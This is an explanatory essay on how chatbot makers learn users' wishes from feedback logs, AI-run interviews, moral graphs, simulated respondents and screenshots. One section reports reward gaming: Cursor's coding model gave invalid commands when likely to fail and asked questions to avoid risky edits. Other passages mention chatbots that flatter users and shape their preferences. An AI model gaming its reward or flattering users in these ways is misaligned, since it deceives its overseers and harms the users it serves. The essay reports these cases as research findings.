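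In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had an AI model sort the users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% were retries of the same request with some feedback added, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% were retries with feedback. These messages provide much of the negative feedback that is missing from data on what users copy, but they don't capture people who give up without writing again.

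The researchers had a small model rewrite its own answer in response to each complaint, then trained it to prefer the rewritten version. Another AI model compared its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. When the small model also received a summary of each user's past preferences, its win rate rose from 31.3% to 54.9%. Training on rewrites that ignored the complaint raised it to 47.3%, so the users' words accounted for roughly a third of the gain. Ten people who compared answers preferred the trained model to the original in 73% of cases.

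When the researchers skipped a step that filtered out bad data, the model improved by 2.5 percentage points instead of more than 23. Some users make harmful requests or contradict themselves, so the researchers needed a separate reward model to select which rewrites to learn from. The system therefore still depended on somebody's earlier judgment of what a good answer looks like.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from follow-up messages without a reward model. The chatbot goes back over its first answer after reading the user's reply and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word. The training signal for a word is

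log(probability after reading the reply / probability before)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the chatbot answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user complains that she wanted only one word. The chatbot may have given "water" a probability of 40% at first, but only 4% when the probability is recomputed with the complaint included. The training signal is the log of the ratio between the two, log(0.1) or about −2.3, and because it is negative, training makes the extra words less likely next time. If the user instead changes the subject, the probabilities barely change, so the message provides almost no training signal.

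One model trained on 14,000 real conversations, which other researchers had selected for containing feedback, improved on every benchmark in the researchers' main comparison, though mostly by one to three percentage points. Training on a random sample of conversations instead produced smaller gains and made the model slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

This method is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the chatbot interprets complaints using assumptions people share about what others mean, which it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. It may also have learned people's mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish reasonable corrections from attempts to make the chatbot behave badly.

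Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests which led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users thank a chatbot for doing what it should have refused to do. To test whether the content of complaints helps, they also had a stronger model rewrite answers with or without the user's complaint, then trained smaller models on the results. One smaller model scored 6.9 out of 10 on a set of short questions when the rewrites used the complaint and 6.4 when they didn't. On longer, more complicated questions, it did worse when the rewrites used the complaint. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model which learns to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

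Programmers' edits may be even more informative, because programmers have a practical reason to fix what is wrong. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor trains its model on what programmers do with its suggestions. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

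Cursor also had trouble with missing negatives. Its engineers had discarded cases in which the model gave an invalid command, so the model learned to give one when it was likely to fail at a task. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model started asking questions to avoid making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers saw the number of edits falling and changed the reward again.

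Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate them. This is plausible for programming, where bad code soon causes problems, but much less so for Williams and colleagues' gullible users, who were pleased with the answers that harmed them.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse and eye movements as feedback on a chatbot's answers. Its reward model can't score an answer without these signals, so a company would have to show people new answers in every round of training. Gaze may help show which part of an answer caught someone's attention, but a person can stare at a sentence because it is useful or because it makes no sense.

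### What better statistics can fix

Statistical methods work best when the company knows what it wants to measure and has a few trustworthy answers to compare with the log. It can then correct for people who like a response without copying it, for kinds of responses that rarely get a reaction, and for the position of a link on the page. With more data, it can also check rare groups of users separately. If Williams and colleagues' chatbot had been a real product, the company might have found the problem by looking at the most dependent 2% of its users, provided it used a measure other than their approval.

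This kind of correction cannot determine whether the man who reads clickbait is doing what he wants. If the company asks him right after he reads an article whether he liked it, he may say yes, and the corrected reward model will predict that answer very accurately. The company still has to decide whether his enjoyment of the article matters more than the plan he made the night before.

Corrections don't remove this difficulty either. If the woman who asked a chatbot about her brother had answered its draft with "Make it sterner," the system would have learned that she found its messages too mild, but not that she came to regret writing at all. To learn from her regret, the company would have to go back to her and ask what she would want the chatbot to do the next time she is angry.

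## Interviews conducted and interpreted by AI

A language model can interview thousands of people at once and ask each of them follow-up questions, so it could reach more of the users who may regret following a chatbot's advice than a company could by phone. Researchers have also used language models to identify people's values from interviews, predict how interviewees would answer new questions, and infer people's motives from what appears on their screens.

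### Interviewing 1,250 professionals

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a version of Claude interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs about using AI at work. Anthropic could see from its logs what people did while talking to Claude, but not what they did with the answers or how they felt about them.

Researchers gave the model their research goals, some hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing. The model drafted the questions and the researchers edited them. The model then held a written conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each person, following these questions but also asking about whatever came up. A researcher analyzed the transcripts with the model's help, while separate software grouped them into themes and counted how many people raised each one.

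Some of the results would have been hard to get from logs. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and one fact-checker kept quiet about using it because of many people's feelings about AI. All 125 creative workers wanted to stay in control of their work, but many then admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions, which a survey that asked only whether control mattered would have missed. One artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

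Almost all participants (97.6%) rated their satisfaction with the interviews at least five out of seven. This is weak evidence that the interviews were accurate, since people also give high ratings to chatbots that flatter them.

### Do people collaborate with AI or delegate to it?

Anthropic distinguishes augmentation, in which a person and an AI work on a task together, from automation, in which the AI does the task. Of the people it interviewed, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. Of the Claude conversations it analyzed, 47% involved augmentation and 49% automation, with the rest unclassified.

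One explanation is that people described their habits too favorably. If colleagues look down on those who let AI do their work, "I use it to help me think" is a more comfortable answer than "it writes my reports". Some interviewees may also have been describing how they used to work. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, the series of usage studies behind the comparison, found that the share of conversations in which people delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%.

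The logs may be misleading too. Someone who asks for a draft and then rewrites it in another program appears in the log to have delegated the whole job. The interviewees may also have used other companies' AI for some tasks, and they were a different group from the people in the logs.

One of the two results also counts people, while the other counts conversations. Suppose 65 out of 100 people mostly collaborate with AI, and each has 10 conversations a week, 7 of them collaborative. The other 35 mostly delegate, and each has 15 conversations a week, 3 of them collaborative. Then 560 of the 1,175 conversations, or about 48%, are collaborative, even though all 100 people described themselves correctly.

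Anthropic mentions most of these explanations but can't choose between them with this data. It would need to compare each person's account with their own conversations, ideally by asking about one recent task, as Lukoff and colleagues did when they went through a timeline of each participant's phone use.

### What 80,508 Claude users wanted

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, explains that everyone answered the same main questions, plus follow-ups that depended on their answers. Claude then assigned each person's main wish to one category.

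The largest group, 19%, wanted to do better work. Many others began by talking about productivity but described other goals when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible. Some wanted to automate email so they could spend more time with their families. A worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. In all, 11% mainly wanted time for other people and leisure.

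The follow-up question works much like laddering and has the same weakness, since even a person who simply enjoys being good at her job has to name a further goal. Anthropic concludes that most of the wishes "collapse into an underlying desire" to live better, but an interviewer who keeps asking what something is for will probably get that answer with almost any product.

The interviews did bring out regrets that a thumbs-up would not have recorded. One user in South Korea had talked to Claude instead of a friend when their friendship was going through a difficult period, and lost the friend. "I should have talked with that friend, not you," the user told the interviewer.

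The order of the questions may have affected the results. People first described what they wanted from AI, and then how its development might go against that. Those who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, perhaps partly because they were asked for the downside of their own wish. Anthropic replies that an effect of question order should be about equally strong for all five topics it examined, but the link between hope and fear varied a lot among them. This is a reasonable argument that the order doesn't explain everything.

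An AI interviewer makes it easy to measure such an effect directly, by asking a random half of the participants about their fears first. If 20% of people mention a fear, the rule of thumb for A/B tests gives 16 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 1,000 interviews per group, to detect a difference of five percentage points. Few teams of human interviewers could conduct that many, but Anthropic had about 80,000 interviews.

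In one respect, people's accounts agreed with the logs. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compares people's worries about losing their jobs with how much Claude is used for the tasks in their occupations. People in the top quarter on this usage measure mentioned the worry three times as often as those in the bottom quarter. However, Claude had to infer people's occupations and worries from passing remarks, and it may have been more likely to interpret a vague remark as worry about job loss when it came from a software engineer than when it came from a teacher. Anthropic recommends checking the findings with a survey that asks about both directly.

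### Turning a conversation into a value

A category such as "time freedom" gives an engineer little guidance on how a chatbot should answer a particular question. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to describe values precisely enough to train an AI on them. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may look for a place that is open and that suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

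Their procedure has five steps:

1. A participant chooses one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and says what the chatbot should consider when it answers.
2. GPT-4 asks follow-up questions. If the participant offers a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", it may ask what good thing the slogan protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
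3. GPT-4 writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can edit the card until it fits.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three of them and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If most participants say yes, software draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. All the values and arrows together make up the "moral graph".

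The cards can separate values that share a name. For one person, honesty may mean admitting how weak the evidence is, and for another, noticing how their words could be misunderstood. A card for the woman with the shopping list might include "decisions my father can still make himself" and "help that he can turn down". A designer could check a new feature against these more easily than against "respect for his independence".

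Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a formula invented for ranking web pages. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values. If some participants judge value A wiser than B, and others judge C wiser than A, both judgments raise C's rank, even if few people compared C with B.

In a trial with 500 Americans, the process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. About 97% arrived at a card. Afterwards, 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's final position was fair, even after seeing which value others had judged wiser. Among people who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top of the ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is some evidence that the graph can pick out the views of people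 with experience, but it comes from only one value in one scenario.

The stories are the weakest part of the procedure, because Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants therefore saw only the case for each change. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by having half of the participants read an equally good GPT-4 story about the opposite change. If most people in each group approved of the story they read, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's writing more than the values.

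Participants also chose values from one of the other requests about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply widely. It could also mean the cards are so agreeable that they seem to suit almost any situation.

### Are preferences enough?

Instead of interviewing people, a company could show them two answers and ask which one they prefer. Most research on aligning AI with people relies on similar thinking, according to Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. It assumes that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, that a single score can represent those preferences, and that an AI should try to raise the score.

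Comparing two answers takes seconds, and a reward model trained on the comparisons can score answers that nobody has rated. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, past choices predicted new ones slightly better than written instructions did.

Tan and colleagues object that a preference is only a ranking, and that people construct rankings from reasons. Without the reasons, it is hard to know what they would want in a new situation. Suppose the recipe company knows only that the woman prefers one shopping list to five separate recipes, and is considering an AI agent that would order her father's groceries automatically. Based on her past choices, the agent might score highly because it saves even more time. Anyone who knew that she wants her father to decide for himself would expect her to object.

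They also argue that people can't always weigh their values on one scale. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom, and find neither option better. If researchers insist on an answer, they will record a preference that the person doesn't have.

Tan and colleagues argue that whether an action is helpful depends on what the other person is trying to do and whether the action furthers it, so helpfulness isn't simply a visible feature of an answer. This responds to a defense of preferences that someone could offer, which is that engineers can build reasons into the score, for example by giving points for helpfulness and honesty. How much this problem matters depends on how far new situations differ from old ones. Preferences may be enough to choose between two cooking videos, but an assistant that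 acts on someone's behalf will often face choices that nobody has rated.

Tan and colleagues don't think an assistant should simply adopt its user's values either. They want it to follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on. A moral graph could be one way to find such standards, since its participants say what a chatbot should consider when it answers somebody else.

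### Predicting what interviewees would say

A company might be able to use a long interview to answer questions that the interviewer never asked. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and did so again two weeks later.

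The researchers gave a language model information about one person at a time and had it predict that person's answers. They removed questions that closely matched something in the interview. After an earlier analysis with GPT-4o, they repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and got these results:

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
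| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic model did little better than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview closed half the gap between that baseline and people's consistency in their own answers, and adding survey answers raised that to two thirds.

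In the best-known result from the original version, the interview-based models reached 85% of participants' own consistency, according to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). The equivalent figure in the new test is 87% (69.4 divided by 79.5), but always giving the most common answer would reach 75%.

Interviews did no better overall than survey answers, perhaps because the model had to predict other survey answers. Surveys were more useful for attitudes, and interviews for people's background and work. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each two-hour interview, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. The deleted parts may still have contained things that matter to a designer, since the General Social Survey has no question about why someone copies out a shopping list.

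Interviews didn't help to predict what people did with real money. In five economic games, including one where people decided how much to give to a stranger, predictions based on interviews, surveys or both were no closer to people's choices than assuming everyone made the average choice. The predictions overstated how consistently people pursued their own earnings. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of everyday behavior, so telemetry may provide something that a two-hour interview does not.

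The models also exaggerated differences between groups. In five experiments, simulations based on interviews and surveys typically overestimated the effect by a factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for demographic simulations. Because the number of people an A/B test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, a company that planned a test with the better simulations would recruit only about a twenty-fourth of the people it needed.

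Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that. They write that their results don't establish that simulations can or should replace people. Simulated users are particularly unsuitable for finding unexpected reasons. If the woman didn't mention her father in the interview, a model could still fluently explain why she uses the meal plan, but the explanation wouldn't include him.

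### Inferring motives from screenshots

Zhao and colleagues try to find people's motives without interviewing them. Their method, behavior latticing, starts with screenshots that software takes while someone uses a computer, and builds up an interpretation in three layers:

1. A language model describes what the person did, for example that she asked ChatGPT to make a paper more theoretical and then complained that the result was pretentious.
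2. For each day, another model groups observations that form a pattern or conflict with each other, and suggests a motive for each group. One observation can support several motives.
3. The model does the same with the suggested motives from different days, which helps to separate lasting concerns from passing ones.

One participant checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in programming contests and the salaries of his peers. The model inferred that he often judged himself by comparison with others. He knew about all three habits but hadn't connected them.

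Nine people rated statements about themselves, some from this method and some from an existing system that mostly records facts. On a scale from −3 to 3, this method's statements scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, compared with −0.37 for the existing system's. For accuracy, this method scored 1.30 and the existing system scored 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but a study of nine people is too small to show that the two methods are equally accurate.

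In a second trial, 12 other people let an assistant called Dawn observe their computers for at least four days. Dawn then used the motives it had inferred to suggest ways to help with their current tasks. Participants rated these suggestions and, for comparison, others based only on facts about the task. For someone writing a report, the task-based suggestion was an outline. Dawn had inferred that the writer switched to social media when the work felt uncertain, so it offered to divide the report into small steps with planned breaks.

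Across 140 suggestions, Dawn's scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing people's underlying needs, and the others scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These are ratings of proposals, and Dawn was less successful at carrying them out. It completed 72% of the actions the researchers tested, and participants rated the quality slightly below the middle of the scale. The trial was too short to show whether anyone's work or life improved.

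### Does this mean that telemetry can show reasons?

Screenshots are telemetry, since software records them automatically. If a model can infer from them that someone is afraid of seeming pretentious, then telemetry can sometimes reveal people's reasons.

But besides clicks, screenshots include emails, drafts and messages to chatbots, in which people often explain themselves. If the woman with the shopping list had written to her brother, "I copy it out so Dad can do his own shopping," a model could find her reason without an interview. If she had never written about it, the screenshots would show only a list on her screen for forty seconds. The model could guess she was cooking for someone, but would have little basis for choosing between her father, a neighbor and a dinner party.

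Like the chatbots that learn from users' complaints, the model relies on assumptions about people that aren't in the logs. A good model with rich logs can produce useful guesses about people's reasons, but Zhao and colleagues still had to ask people whether the guesses were right.

### Plausible but false motives

Asking people to rate an inferred motive is an imperfect check, since they may accept it just because it sounds like them. For example, many busy people would agree that their commitments compete with their desire to learn. Researchers could measure this tendency by mixing in motives inferred for other participants. If people rated those almost as accurate as the motives inferred for them, the method would have revealed little about each person.

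Some of Zhao and colleagues' participants rejected the model's inferences. One inference was that a man's cooking with friends was a harmful distraction from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that this was a problem. Another participant said the system had observed her only during spring break, so its statements didn't fit how she saw herself in general. An assistant that acted on such mistakes could discourage people from things they value.

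An interview can also create the values that people report in it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interacting with AI, so a system can satisfy people by shaping what they want. Participants in the moral graph trial said they finished with a better idea of what mattered to them. They may have discovered something they already valued, or adopted GPT-4's wording because it appealed to them. Researchers could ask them again two weeks later, without showing them the card, to see whether they describe the same value and whether it fits their recent choices.

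Using one model for every step makes mistakes harder to notice. In Anthropic's larger study, Claude conducted the interviews, categorized the answers and selected quotations. If Claude tends to interpret vague answers as a wish for family time, it may ask leading follow-up questions and then put the replies in that category. Two human coders can at least find where they disagree. Anthropic could estimate Claude's error rate to within about five percentage points by having people code 400 random transcripts without seeing Claude's categories.

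### Privacy and what an interviewer can't see

People tell interviewers things they would not enter in a form, which makes the transcripts useful but also sensitive. Anthropic published the transcripts of its first 1,250 interviews with participants' consent, while Park and colleagues have not released theirs. For sessions after March 23, 2026, Anthropic tells participants that, subject to their choices, it may combine their answers with summaries of how groups of people use Claude, link their answers across studies, and share them with outside researchers or journalists. Combining interviews with usage data could help explain why people's accounts of using AI differ from the logs, but it also means participants reveal more.

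Screenshots can also capture information about people who never agreed to take part. If a participant emails her brother about their father's diabetes, the software may record the father's illness. Zhao and colleagues didn't save screenshots from sensitive websites and used services that promised not to keep or reuse the data. They also warn that others could use the method for surveillance or persuasion. An advertiser who knew that someone judges himself by his peers' salaries could use that to make him feel inadequate.

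Neither an AI interviewer nor a screen recorder replaces a visit. Anthropic's interviewer works only in text, so it misses tone of voice and facial expressions. It also depends on people to mention what matters, and they often leave out what seems too ordinary. The woman might say she uses the app for shopping and not think to add that she copies the list by hand. A researcher in her kitchen would see her do it and could ask to look at the paper.

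AI interviews could help a company decide which kitchens to visit. If 10,000 users answered a few open questions and 300 mentioned cooking for someone else, a researcher could visit a dozen of those 300. The company would still need to look for people a chatbot in the app can't reach, including the father, who has no smartphone.
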